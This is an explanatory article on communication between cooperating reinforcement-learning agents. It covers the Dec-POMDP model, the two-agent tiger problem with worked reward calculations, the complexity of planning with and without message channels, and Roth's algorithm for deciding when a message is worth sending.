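# Learned communication between cooperating reinforcement-learning agents: TarMAC, R-MADDPG and the Dec-POMDP

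## Teams whose members see different things

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several decision-making programs, or agents, learn by trial and error to pursue a common goal in a shared environment. Much of the difficulty is that each agent sees only some of what matters. One way to address this is learned communication, in which designers give the agents a channel for messages and training determines what the messages mean. Two such systems are TarMAC, in which each agent weighs incoming messages by their relevance to itself, and R-MADDPG, which combines memory with a limited number of messages. The theory behind them is older and comes from research on planning under uncertainty, where the standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP.

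Roth's doctoral thesis, *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams* (2007), describes the four-legged Sony robots that played football in the RoboCup tournaments. Before 2002 these robots had no radio link. Both attackers searched for the ball separately, and when both saw it at the same time they often got in each other's way, although each was acting sensibly on what its own camera showed. From 2002 the robots could send each other the ball's position.

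### Two agents, two doors

A much smaller example can be worked out by hand. Two agents stand in a hallway with two closed doors. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other, and at the start the tiger is equally likely to be behind either. At every step, each agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the left or on the right, and each sound is correct with probability 0.7, independently of the other. If either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random door and the sounds of that step carry no information.

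Nair and colleagues introduced this two-agent tiger problem in 2003, adapting a single-agent puzzle. In their version, an agent that listens hears correctly 85% of the time; the 0.7 figure comes from Roth. The agents cannot observe each other's actions or learn whether they met the tiger or the treasure. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) acknowledges that hiding this outcome is not the most natural choice. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) still uses the problem and includes a version for any number of agents.

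The reward goes to the team as a whole. Roth's appendix gives these values:

| What the two agents do | Team reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | +9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger door, the other listens | −101 |

The penalty for a wrong choice is half as large when the agents make it together as when they choose differently. The designers included this difference to give each agent a reason to consider what its teammate is about to do.

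### The model, part by part

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, a paper they first presented in 2000, defined the Dec-POMDP. The version below follows Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*. It has these parts:

- A finite set of **agents**, numbered 1 to n.
- A set S of **states**. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, and a distribution b₀ says how likely each state is at the start. The tiger problem has two states, tiger left and tiger right.
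- A set Aᵢ of **actions** for each agent i. The agents act at the same time, and their choices together make up a joint action **a** = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩. In the tiger problem three actions each make nine joint actions.
- A **transition function** T(s, **a**, s′), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the team takes joint action **a**. If both agents listen, the tiger stays where it is.
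- A set of **observations** for each agent. In the tiger problem there are two, "heard left" and "heard right".
- An **observation function** O(**a**, s′, **o**), the probability of the joint observation **o** = ⟨o₁, …, oₙ⟩ after the team takes **a** and the world arrives in s′. Agent i receives only its own component oᵢ. With the tiger on the left and both agents listening, both hear "left" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.
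- A **reward function** R(s, **a**), which returns one number for the whole team.
- A **horizon** H, the number of steps until the end. If the process has no end, a discount factor γ below 1 takes its place and makes later rewards count for less.

A Dec-POMDP is cooperative because the agents share a single reward function, so none can gain at another's expense. It is decentralised because each agent has its own observations. The definition does not include messages between agents.

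An agent does not see the state, so it does better if it remembers its history hᵢ, which is everything it has observed, done and been told so far. The basic model has no messages, so the history is just the sequence of the agent's own actions and observations. A local policy πᵢ assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every history the agent might have. A joint policy π is one local policy per agent, and its value is the total reward the team can expect from following it from the start. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding the joint policy with the highest value. At least one best joint policy is always deterministic.

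The number of such rules grows quickly with the number of decisions. Over four decisions in the tiger problem, an agent could face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different sequences of sounds. With three possible actions for each sequence, the agent has 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, local policies, and two agents have about 200 trillion pairs of policies. Letting each agent react only to its latest observation would shrink the search, but Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history.

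### How this differs from its neighbours

With a single agent, the Dec-POMDP reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The lone agent also works from incomplete evidence. It can, however, condense its history into a belief, a probability for each state, and update that belief with Bayes' rule after each step:

b′(s′) ∝ O(**a**, s′, **o**) × Σₛ T(s, **a**, s′) b(s)

The sign ∝ means one rescales the results to add up to 1. The belief contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the next choice.

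A team member cannot compute this sum, because the formula contains every agent's actions and observations. If the team pooled them, it would reach a distribution called the joint belief. In a Dec-POMDP without messages, the joint belief is well defined, but in general no agent can compute it. Each agent must instead consider what the others may have seen and will therefore do, while the others consider the same about it. This is the intuitive reason why exact planning is much harder for a Dec-POMDP than for a POMDP.

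A team whose members all see the full state does not have this problem. Every agent can work out the best joint action from the same facts and perform its own part, provided the team has a convention for breaking ties. In a middle case, no agent sees everything, but their combined observations would reveal the state. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011, dating from 2004) illustrates this with two robots trying to meet on a grid, each of which knows its own square but not the other's. The tiger problem is harder in this respect because combining the sounds that the two agents hear still leaves some doubt about where the tiger is.

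If the agents could pool their full histories at every step, as free, instant and complete communication would allow, the team would behave like one agent that chooses joint actions. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as a separate setting, centralised execution, because it breaks the Dec-POMDP's requirement that each agent's policy depend only on its own information.

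### What talking is worth for one decision

Suppose both agents have listened once and have one decision left before the game ends. How much would it help if they could tell each other what they heard?

Start with the case in which they can. Before anyone listens, each door hides the tiger with probability 0.5. The chance that both agents hear "left" is

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.245 + 0.045 = 0.29

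where the first term covers a tiger on the left and two correct sounds, and the second a tiger on the right and two mistakes. By symmetry the chance that both hear "right" is also 0.29. The agents therefore agree with probability 0.58 and disagree with probability 0.42.

If both heard "left", the joint belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.245 / 0.29 ≈ 0.845. The options are then:

- both open the right door: 0.845 × 20 − 0.155 × 50 ≈ +9.1
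- one opens the right door while the other listens: 0.845 × 9 − 0.155 × 101 ≈ −8.1
- both listen: −2

Opening together is clearly best. If the sounds disagree, they cancel out and the joint belief returns to 0.5. Opening the same door is then worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 50 = −15, so the agents should listen and accept −2. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives the value of the decision with pooled observations:

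0.58 × 9.14 + 0.42 × (−2) = 5.30 − 0.84 ≈ **+4.5**

Now remove the messages. Each agent has only its own sound and believes it with probability 0.7. If each trusts its ears and opens the door opposite the sound, both are right with probability 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.09, and they open different doors with probability 0.42:

0.49 × 20 − 0.09 × 50 − 0.42 × 100 = 9.8 − 4.5 − 42 = **−36.7**

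The first two terms add up to +5.3, so the loss comes entirely from the cases in which the agents act differently. If one agent acts on what it heard while the other listens, the expected reward is still negative, at 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 101 = −24. Each agent has nine possible rules for turning one sound into one action, which makes 81 pairs of rules. In the best pair, both agents ignore what they heard and listen again, for a reward of −2.

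Communication thus raises the expected reward for this decision by about 6.5 points, with each agent sending just one bit. Most of this gain requires both bits. If only one agent can speak, the best plan is for it to open the door that its own observation suggests is safe and for the other to open the same door. This yields 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 50 = −1, only one point better than silence.

The gain from communication also depends on how accurate the observations are. With Nair and colleagues' accuracy of 0.85 and the same rewards, pooling observations raises the expected reward to about +12.8, almost 15 points more than the −2 that the silent pair can achieve at best. The gain is zero if hearing is perfect, because each agent already knows where the tiger is, and also if hearing is no better than chance, because the agents have no useful information to share. Messages help between these extremes,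 where each agent knows something useful but cannot be sure that its team-mate knows the same.

A longer game changes the calculation, because listening then also gives the agents information for later steps. The conclusion about pooled evidence still holds. In Roth's version, a team that shares everything over an unlimited horizon also opens a door once both agents have heard the same sound. When sending a message reduces the team's reward, deciding whether to send it is a separate planning problem.

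### Messages and telling actions

The exchange in this calculation is explicit communication, in which messages travel over a channel that exists for that purpose. Agents can also communicate implicitly, through ordinary actions that their team-mates observe. Goldman and Zilberstein, who call the two forms direct and indirect, give the example of two robots that agree in advance to meet at one place if robot 1 sees robot 2 at location A, and at another place otherwise. Robot 2's position then works as a signal, although robot 2 has sent no message. They distinguish both forms from coordination through a shared fact that neither agent controls, as when the agents meet at one place in sunshine and another in rain.

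The cooperative card game Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own, involves both explicit and implicit communication. Players may give a limited number of hints about each other's cards, and every move is visible to all. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) attributes the implicit information to a player's reasons for choosing a move, as distinct from the move's effects. By considering what a partner would have done if they had seen other cards, a player can learn more than a hint literally contains. Skilled players use this to get two cards played with one hint.

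Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, turned that idea into a training method. They reserved the actions that mainly reveal information, such as hints, for sending messages, and fixed a code that assigns a message to each one. All agents share the code, so any agent that sees the action can read the message. The channel consists of game actions but works almost like an explicit one. In Hanabi their agents averaged 24.91 points out of 25, against 23.81 for the best earlier learning algorithm. The result shows how much information an action can carry, but the conditions were favourable because all the agents learned the code beforehand and the chosen actions had little or no other effect on the game.

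Most actions have effects besides communication, and agents that inform each other through such actions communicate implicitly. In *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 29 publications, Wittner (2026) reports that implicit communication needs little computation and scales well because it needs no separate channel. However, observers must distinguish deliberate signals from side effects of ordinary behaviour, and an action that has to both serve the task and inform others may do neither well. In the tiger problem, implicit communication is practically impossible because the agents cannot see each other, and when one opens a door, the other hears only a random sound that it cannot distinguish from a normal one. The agents can combine what they each hear only through a separate channel.

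### How agents learn to act

Unlike a planner, a reinforcement-learning agent usually has no model of the probabilities and rewards it faces. It observes, acts, receives a reward and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes why this is harder in teams. While one agent learns, its team-mates are learning too, so the same action in the same situation may bring different results as training continues. A shared reward also does not show which agent earned it. If one agent walks away from a resource just as its partner collects another, the team's reward rises, and the first agent may learn to walk away.

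**Policy gradients.** One family of methods represents each agent's policy as a neural network that takes in the history and puts out a probability for every action. Training nudges the network's parameters ψᵢ in the direction that raises the expected return J, the total reward over an episode. In the cooperative case Amato writes this direction as

∇J = E[ Q(**h**, **a**) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) ]

Here ∇ log πᵢ points towards parameters that make the chosen action more likely, and Q(**h**, **a**) is the return the team can expect after joint action **a** in joint history **h**. The update makes actions with high values more probable. The shared Q also illustrates the credit problem. When two agents in the tiger problem open different doors, Q is about −100 for both, so the update makes both choices less likely, even though one agent picked the treasure.

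**Actor and critic.** The value Q is unknown, and estimates from a few episodes vary wildly. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates their value during training. After each step the critic compares its prediction with what happened, using the error

δ = r + γ Q(**h**′, **a**′) − Q(**h**, **a**)

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, minus the old estimate. The critic adjusts itself to shrink this error, and the actor follows the critic's estimates. Many versions subtract from Q the average value of the situation, so that the actor learns whether an action was better than usual. This steadies learning without changing where it is heading.

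An agent's history grows with every step, while a plain neural network takes an input of fixed size. A recurrent network summarizes the history in an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates with each new observation. In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard "left" twice should assign probability 0.845 to the tiger being on the left. An agent without memory uses only the latest sound, so it assigns only 0.7. A recurrent network can learn something like a running tally of sounds, although training is not guaranteed to find a good summary.

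**Centralised training, decentralised execution.** Engineers often train a team in a simulator, where training can use information about everything in the simulation, and then deploy it where each agent has only its own observations and the messages it receives. Each agent commonly has its own actor, which sees only that agent's history, while a single critic that sees all histories and actions helps train all the actors. The engineers discard the critic after training. Amato says that nobody has formally defined the approach, and he includes any method that trains with information unavailable during execution.

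The policies a central critic helps train are still decentralised, which limits how much it can improve them. In the one-decision tiger problem, a critic given the tiger's location could help two agents learn faster that opening a door after a single sound is a mistake. It could not raise their expected reward above −2, because each agent still acts on one sound without knowing what the other heard. They need a message to reach +4.5.

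## What a message channel adds to the Dec-POMDP

In the early 2000s, two pairs of researchers added a message channel to the Dec-POMDP of Bernstein and colleagues. Their models differ in detail, but both treat sending a message as a choice separate from taking an action, with its own policy and its own penalty.

### Two models of a team that can talk

Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, a paper that dates from 2002, introduced a model they call the COM-MTDP, after the title. It gives each agent i a set Σᵢ of messages. Messages change what team-mates know and leave the state of the world alone. The team's reward has one part for actions and one for messages:

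R(s, **a**, **σ**) = R_A(s, **a**) + R_Σ(s, **σ**)

Here **σ** is the combination of messages that the agents send, and R_Σ is never positive. A message can therefore raise the team's total reward only by leading to better actions. If R_Σ is always zero, messages carry no penalty. The model also covers a team without a channel, by making the penalty for its messages infinite.

Each step runs in a fixed order:

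1. Each agent observes.
2. Each agent sends a message, which its message policy selects on the basis of its history.
3. All messages arrive at once and without errors, and each agent adds them to its history.
4. Each agent acts, following an action policy that uses the updated history.

An agent needs two policies because it knows more when it acts than when it speaks.

Goldman and Zilberstein presented their version, the Dec-POMDP-Com, in 2003. It adds to the Dec-POMDP an alphabet Σ of messages that all agents share and a function C_Σ that gives the penalty for sending each message. The alphabet includes a null message, which means sending nothing and has no penalty. Their agents act, observe and then send, which is the same cycle with a different starting point. *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs* (2011) describes a message policy as a rule that assigns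 a message to any possible sequence of observations and messages received.

The penalty for communicating can apply to each sender for its own message, or once to a joint exchange in which the agents share messages whenever one of them asks to. Goldman and Zilberstein analyse only joint exchanges of this kind that reveal the full state to every agent.

Silence can also carry information. Suppose that each message in the tiger problem reduces the team's reward and that both agents have listened once. They could agree to speak only after hearing the tiger on the left. Silence then means that an agent heard it on the right, so both agents learn both sounds, and the team sends one message on average instead of two.

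### With free messages, telling everything is enough

A designer who adds a channel has to decide what the agents should say. Pynadath and Tambe's second theorem shows that if messages are free, no protocol beats one in which every agent reports every observation, because a team that reports everything can imitate any other team.

Take any protocol X, which may involve silence, summaries or even lies. A second team reports all its observations and imitates X as follows.

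1. At the start, every agent's history is empty under either protocol.
2. At each step, every agent in the second team learns what all the others have observed.
3. X prescribes a definite message for every history, and the whole team knows X. Each agent can therefore work out which messages everyone would have sent under X.
4. From these messages and its own observations, each agent reconstructs the history it would have had under X, and it takes the action that X prescribes for that history.
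5. The second team's actions match those of the first, so the world develops with the same probabilities and the rewards are the same. The additional messages cost nothing.

The second team can therefore earn at least as much as a team using any protocol X, and it may earn more by using its extra information. In the tiger problem, the protocol in which only one agent speaks is worth −1. A team that reports everything can match that by ignoring the other agent's reports, and it can reach +4.5 by using them.

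The proof requires that messages carry no penalty, arrive immediately and reliably, and use an alphabet large enough to express every observation. It also requires the agents to know one another's policies. A planner can supply this knowledge by computing the joint policy in advance, but agents still learning what messages mean do not have it.

### When every message costs the same

Communication is rarely free, so Goldman and Zilberstein studied teams whose reward falls with each exchange. Their first theorem concerns Dec-MDPs, problems in which the agents' pooled observations always reveal the state. If every message other than the null message lowers the reward by the same amount, no alphabet is better than the language of observations, in which an agent sends what it has just observed or sends nothing.

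After the two agents exchange observations, both know the state. The future depends on the past only through the state, and the agents already know each other's policies, so no other message could leave them better informed. A shorter message would not reduce the communication penalty, which is the same for every message. Goldman and Zilberstein mention commitments, instructions and feedback as other possible kinds of message and leave them for later work.

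The theorem fails if some messages carry a larger penalty than others. If one of Goldman and Zilberstein's grid robots incurs a smaller penalty for sending one coordinate than for sending two, it may do better to send only one, or to send its distance from a landmark that both robots know.

It also fails if the pooled observations don't determine the state, as in the tiger problem. Suppose both agents listen twice in silence, may then send each other one message, and then make their last decision. If each agent sends only its latest sound, the earlier sounds stay private. When the latest sounds disagree, they cancel out, and each agent has only its private sound to go on. This is the silent problem from the previous section, where the team can get at most −2. When the latest sounds agree, opening the opposite door together is worth +9.1, and the private sounds cannot improve on that. The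 average is +4.5, the same as if each agent had listened only once.

Now let each agent send a tally instead: "two left", "one of each" or "two right". The team then pools four sounds. All four agree with probability 0.248, three of them agree with probability 0.487, and they split evenly with probability 0.265. The expected reward for the decision is

0.248 × 17.7 + 0.487 × 9.1 + 0.265 × (−2) ≈ **+8.3**

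With the same penalty per message, sending the tally earns almost four points more than sending the latest observation. The agents could also reach +8.3 by reporting each sound as they hear it, but they would incur the penalty for two exchanges.

### A channel as ordinary actions and observations

Goldman and Zilberstein showed that a Dec-POMDP can already express a message channel, at least for Dec-MDPs in which the messages are observations and all carry the same penalty. They add one bit to the state. When the bit is 0, the agents act as usual. When it is 1, each agent's action is to choose a symbol, and its next observation is the symbol the other agent chose. The rest of the state does not change during this step, and the bit then returns to 0. The penalty for a message becomes an ordinary negative reward.

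*Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) does something similar for agents that can share any selection of their past observations and actions. It turns a problem with H steps into one with 2H steps. In the odd steps, the agents decide what to share, the state does not change, and the reward is minus the cost of sharing. In the even steps, they act.

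Any method that solves Dec-POMDPs can therefore also plan for a team with a channel, once the problem is rewritten in this way. Because of this translation, a channel also cannot make planning fundamentally harder.

### How hard planning is

Complexity theory classifies problems by how quickly the time or memory they need grows with their size. For a team, the standard question is whether any joint policy earns an expected total of at least K, where K is a given number and the horizon is no longer than the number of states. Four classes matter here:

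- **P** contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- **NP** contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory, although the known methods for the hardest of them take exponential time.
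- **NEXP** contains the problems for which checking a proposed solution may take exponential time, because the solution itself may be exponentially long.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents. They proved the same for Dec-MDPs with three or more agents, and their 2002 journal version extended this to two agents. Since P and NEXP provably differ, no polynomial-time method can solve these problems in general. Nobody has ruled out such a method for POMDPs, which are PSPACE-complete.

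The proof uses a puzzle in which one must decide whether an n-by-n grid can be filled with given types of tile without breaking rules about which types may sit next to each other. Bernstein and colleagues turned this into a game for two agents. The game picks two grid positions at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile for its position. The team loses a point if the answers break a rule, for example if the positions are the same but the tiles differ, or if the positions are neighbours and the tiles do not fit together. Neither agent knows the other's position, so each agent's answer for any position must fit the other's answers for every position. The agents can be sure of losing no points only if a correct tiling of the whole grid exists, and the grid can be exponentially larger than the description of the game.

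Free messages make this game easy. The agents tell each other their positions and look up two tiles that fit, and whether the whole grid has a tiling no longer matters. Pynadath and Tambe worked out the effect in general. Every entry in their table means "complete for this class":

| | Each agent sees the state | Pooled observations reveal the state | Pooled observations leave doubt | Nobody observes anything |
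|---|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Messages may have a price | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free messages | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

The entries for free messages follow from the theorem about telling everything, which lets a planner consider only teams that report all their observations and so act as one agent. This agent faces an MDP if the pooled observations reveal the state, and a harder POMDP if they leave some doubt about it. In the two outer columns the channel makes no difference, because the agents have nothing to tell each other.

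Making the problem easier to solve does not necessarily help the team. Pynadath and Tambe point out that removing all the sensors would reduce the complexity from NEXP to NP, but would normally reduce the reward too. Even a problem in P can be too large to solve in practice if it has very many states.

### Why a price brings the difficulty back

The row for priced messages is the same as the row for no channel. Pynadath and Tambe explain that the general case includes teams for which no message is available, and Goldman and Zilberstein similarly note that messages may be too expensive to use. In the tile game, any price above zero is enough to make the problem as hard as it is without a channel. Suppose the question is whether the team can achieve an expected total of exactly zero. Sending even one message with any positive probability would push the total below zero, so the agents have to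 stay silent throughout and need a complete tiling, just as they do without a channel.

In the tiger problem, a silent agent with four decisions has 15 histories and about 14 million policies. With eight decisions it has 255 histories, and the number of policies has 122 digits. If messages carry no penalty, the joint belief depends only on how many more "left" than "right" sounds the team has heard since a door last opened. Over eight decisions this difference takes at most 15 values, and the planner needs one joint action for each value at each step.

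Planning is harder if sending "left" or "right" carries a penalty and silence does not. Each time the agents listen, an agent's history can continue in six ways, since it hears one of two sounds and receives "left", "right" or silence. Over four decisions, there are 259 histories after which it has to choose an action and 86 after which it has to choose what to send. With three options at each, an agent has 3³⁴⁵ possible policies, a number with 165 digits. Without the penalty, a planner can skip this search because it already knows that the agents should report everything. With the penalty, it has to decide after which histories a report is worth sending, and the agent must make this choice before it knows what its team-mate has heard.

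These results concern the best possible policy in the worst case. A team can still come close to the best policy if the reward penalty for sending messages is small. A penalty cannot raise the value of any protocol, so the best protocol with penalties is worth at most as much as full reporting without them. A team that reports everything therefore falls short of the optimum by no more than its total message penalty. The difficult cases are those where this total is large compared with the reward that better coordination would earn.

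Some problems in which messages reduce the reward are also inherently easier. Goldman and Zilberstein consider Dec-MDPs in which each agent's movements and observations depend only on its own situation and actions, as with two robots that cross a grid without affecting each other. These problems are NP-complete, and remain so when the robots can exchange positions for a fixed reduction in their shared reward. Each robot only has to remember the last state they exchanged, its own current position and the time. This simplification no longer holds if, for example, both robots can push the same obstacle from opposite sides.

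### Channels that are late, unreliable or sometimes absent

The classic models assume that messages always arrive immediately. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) replaces this assumption with a model in which communication is intermittent, called the semi-decentralised POMDP (SDec-POMDP).

Each agent has a clock that shows how long it must wait until it can share information again. When the clock is at zero, the agent is connected to a shared memory, called a blackboard, where it adds its own history and can read what the other connected agents have added. A single policy uses the blackboard to choose the actions of all connected agents, while every other agent acts on its own memory. The waiting times are random, and their distribution can depend on the state and on the agents' actions, so an agent may have reason to move to where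 it can make contact. In the earlier models of delayed, noisy or intermittent channels reviewed in the paper, actions do not affect later opportunities to communicate.

Several older models are special cases. If all agents are always connected, the team behaves like a single agent with a POMDP. If no information ever passes through the blackboard, the result is an ordinary Dec-POMDP. With a delay of k steps, the blackboard collects everything, but agents can read only entries at least k steps old. They then share a joint belief about the situation k steps ago, and each adds what it has seen since. Al-Husseini and colleagues also prove that the model is equivalent to the Dec-POMDP-Com, using an earlier translation of the Dec-POMDP-Com into a Dec-POMDP. Random waiting times can also represent lost contact.

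The SDec-POMDP paper concludes that the model is NEXP-complete. The SDec-POMDP is at least as hard as the Dec-POMDP because it includes the Dec-POMDP as a special case. The argument that it is no harder relies on a translation that puts entire histories into the observations. This translation is good evidence that the two models can express the same situations, but weaker evidence that the translated problem stays a similar size.

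They also computed optimal values for several standard test problems under three conditions. In the middle column of this table, agents can share their histories only in particular circumstances:

| Problem and number of steps | Never connected | Sometimes connected | Always connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, 8 | 12.2 | 27.2 | 47.7 |
| Firefighting, 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| Box pushing, 4 | 98.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
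| Mars rovers, contact near survey sites, 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
| Mars rovers, contact near drill sites, 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Medical evacuation at sea, 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

In the tiger problem, the agents have a 75% chance of sharing their histories whenever both listen, which more than doubles their reward. In the firefighting problem, agents can talk only while they are at the same house, but even permanent contact would add very little. The two Mars rows differ only in where the rovers can talk. Drilling requires both rovers at once, and contact near the drill sites recovers almost all the value of permanent contact. Contact near the survey sites adds nothing over six steps. A planner computed these optimal values exactly, so the differences come from the channel, not from luck in training.

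Partial contact also sometimes made planning faster. Planning ten steps of the tiger problem took 271 seconds without contact and less than one second with occasional contact. On the Mars problem, however, planning time rose from 4 seconds to 143 with contact near the survey sites.

### When agents can learn messages and actions together

All these results assume a known model. Learning agents don't have one, and they must learn what to say while they learn how to act. Liu and colleagues ask under what conditions an algorithm can learn both with a reasonable amount of time and experience.

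In this model, agents automatically share some baseline information, such as everything they saw and did up to the previous step. At each step they can also choose to share more, for a penalty. Whether learning is feasible depends largely on the baseline's information structure, meaning who knows what, and when.

The favourable structures are called quasi-classical. In these, whenever one agent's action affects what another agent later knows, the second agent also knows everything the first based its choice on. For example, if robot 1 moves a box that robot 2 will see later, robot 2 must by then know everything robot 1 knew when it moved the box. If robot 2 also always knows which action robot 1 took, the structure is strictly quasi-classical. Sharing everything with a one-step delay satisfies both conditions. A team with no automatic sharing usually satisfies neither.

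Without this property, robot 1 has a reason to move the box partly as a signal. The right conclusion for robot 2 to draw from the box's position then depends on robot 1's whole policy, so an algorithm that changes that policy also changes the meaning of everything robot 2 sees. In a strictly quasi-classical problem that meets the conditions below, what the agents can infer from their shared information does not depend on their earlier policies, so a planner can start at the last step and work backwards without listing all possible pasts. Liu and colleagues convert quasi-classical problems to this form by adding certain past actions to the shared information, then translate the solution back without loss.

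The property is not sufficient on its own. For several of their further conditions, Liu and colleagues prove that the problem can become intractable without them:

- **Informative observations.** Any two different beliefs about the state must lead to noticeably different predictions about the pooled observations. A number γ measures this, and it must be above zero. In the tiger problem, while both agents listen, γ is 0.4 if each sound is correct with probability 0.7.
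- **Decisions about sharing that use only shared information.** An agent can share private observations, but which items it shares may depend only on what everyone already knows. Without this rule, finding the best strategy is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.
- **No use of irrelevant actions.** If an action has no effect on the state, the agents must not share it or base later decisions on it. Dropping this condition also makes the problem NP-hard.
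- **Observations that register change.** The other agents' observations, taken together, must be able to distinguish any two beliefs about the state. Without this, even finding a nearly optimal strategy is PSPACE-hard.
- **Manageable single steps.** Choosing actions for one step, given what each agent knows, must itself be easy. In general it is NP-hard, but it becomes easy in some cases, for instance with certain sharing patterns when the reward is a sum of separate terms for each agent.

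If these conditions hold, the algorithm finds a nearly optimal strategy in quasi-polynomial time for eight patterns of automatic sharing. Quasi-polynomial time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. The amount of experience the agents need is also at most quasi-polynomial.

These guarantees do not extend to most neural systems that learn to communicate. Liu and colleagues note that most experiments in that field have no automatic sharing. A neural network that composes a message from its own private history also breaks the rule that sharing decisions use only shared information. The hardness results concern the worst case, so they do not show that such systems must fail, but the theory does not guarantee that they will find a good protocol.

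The experiments used two small problems, with a one-step delay as the baseline, rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and 20 random seeds. In the tiger problem with ten steps, the team earned 3.31 without additional sharing. When each shared item carried a penalty, the team's net reward was 3.37 at a penalty of 0.1, 3.51 at 0.05 and 3.69 at 0.01. Sharing everything without a penalty brought 3.87. On a three-by-three grid, also over ten steps, the net reward rose from 0.73 without additional sharing to 1.03 at a penalty of 0.01, but it was only 0.15 when the agents shared everything without a penalty. Sharing without a penalty cannot lower the best achievable reward, so the algorithm must have failed to find a good strategy, probably because more shared information gave it many more situations to learn about.

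## Planning when to communicate in a known model

Planning is much easier when messages are free, so several methods first plan as if they were, then have the agents decide while acting whether each message is worth its cost. *Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions* (Roth, Simmons and Veloso, 2005) introduced Dec-Comm, an algorithm built on this idea. Roth's thesis develops it further as ACE-PJB-COMM, where ACE stands for "avoid coordination errors" and PJB for "possible joint beliefs".

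The free-message solution is a joint policy that assigns a joint action to every joint belief, along with a value V(b) for each belief b. This policy is hard to follow without constant messages because no agent knows the joint belief. If each agent estimated it from its own observations, the two agents in the tiger problem could reach opposite estimates and open different doors, which carries a penalty of 100.

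### The tree of possible joint beliefs

To rule out such errors, Roth and colleagues let agents act only on information that the whole team has. All agents know the starting belief and the joint policy, so they can work out the same first joint action. After that, no agent knows what its team-mates observed, but each can build a tree of everything the team might have observed. Each leaf holds one possible sequence of joint observations, its probability and the joint belief it would produce. The agents don't use private observations to build the tree, so they all build the same one.

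After both agents in the tiger problem have listened once, the tree has four leaves:

| Agent 1 hears | Agent 2 hears | Probability | Joint belief that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.29 | 0.845 |
| left | right | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| right | left | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| right | right | 0.29 | 0.155 |

The agents then score each joint action **a** by averaging over the leaves:

score(**a**) = Σ p(leaf) × Q(b, **a**)

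Here b is the leaf's joint belief, and Q(b, **a**) is the immediate reward the team expects from **a** plus the discounted value V of the joint belief that follows. Roth calls this rule Q-POMDP. For the four leaves above, listening scores 29.2, opening the same door scores 10.1, one agent opening a door while the other listens scores −20.9, and opening different doors scores −74.9. Both agents compute the same scores, so both listen.

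If the agents never sent a message, they would listen forever, because the tree stays symmetrical between left and right whatever private evidence they gather. With Roth's discount factor of 0.9, six steps of listening are worth −9.4.

### When a message is worth sending

Messages bring private observations into the shared tree. At each step, every agent goes through the following procedure:

1. It finds the best joint action for the shared tree. This is what the team will do if nobody sends anything.
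2. It makes a private copy of the tree, deletes every leaf that conflicts with its own unsent observations, and rescales the remaining probabilities.
3. It finds the best joint action for this pruned copy, which is what the team would do if the agent sent its observations.
4. It scores both actions on the pruned copy and takes the difference. The pruned copy is the right basis for both scores, because the agent has its evidence whether or not it shares it.
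5. If the difference is larger than the cost of a message, the agent sends all its unsent observations. Every agent then prunes the shared tree to match and repeats the calculation, since the news may make its own observations worth sending.
6. Once nobody has anything more to send, the team takes the best joint action for the shared tree, and each agent adds a new layer of leaves.

Suppose agent 1 hears the tiger on the left at the first step. Its pruned copy has two leaves, one for each sound that agent 2 may have heard. If both agents open the right door, they can expect −1 immediately and about 25.1 from the rest of the game, which restarts once a door opens. This total of 24.1 is less than the 29.2 they can expect from listening. A message would not change what the team does, so agent 1 stays silent.

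If agent 1 hears "left" again, its own two sounds put the tiger on the left with probability 0.845. Opening the right door now has an expected immediate reward of 9.1 and a total score of 34.219, against 32.758 for listening. The penalty for a message in Roth's example is close to zero, so agent 1 sends its two sounds. It would do so for any penalty below 1.46, the difference between the two scores.

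What happens next depends on agent 2:

- If it also heard "left" twice, it sends its sounds at the same time, and the joint belief rises to 0.967.
- If it heard one sound of each kind, it has nothing to add, and both agents open the right door.
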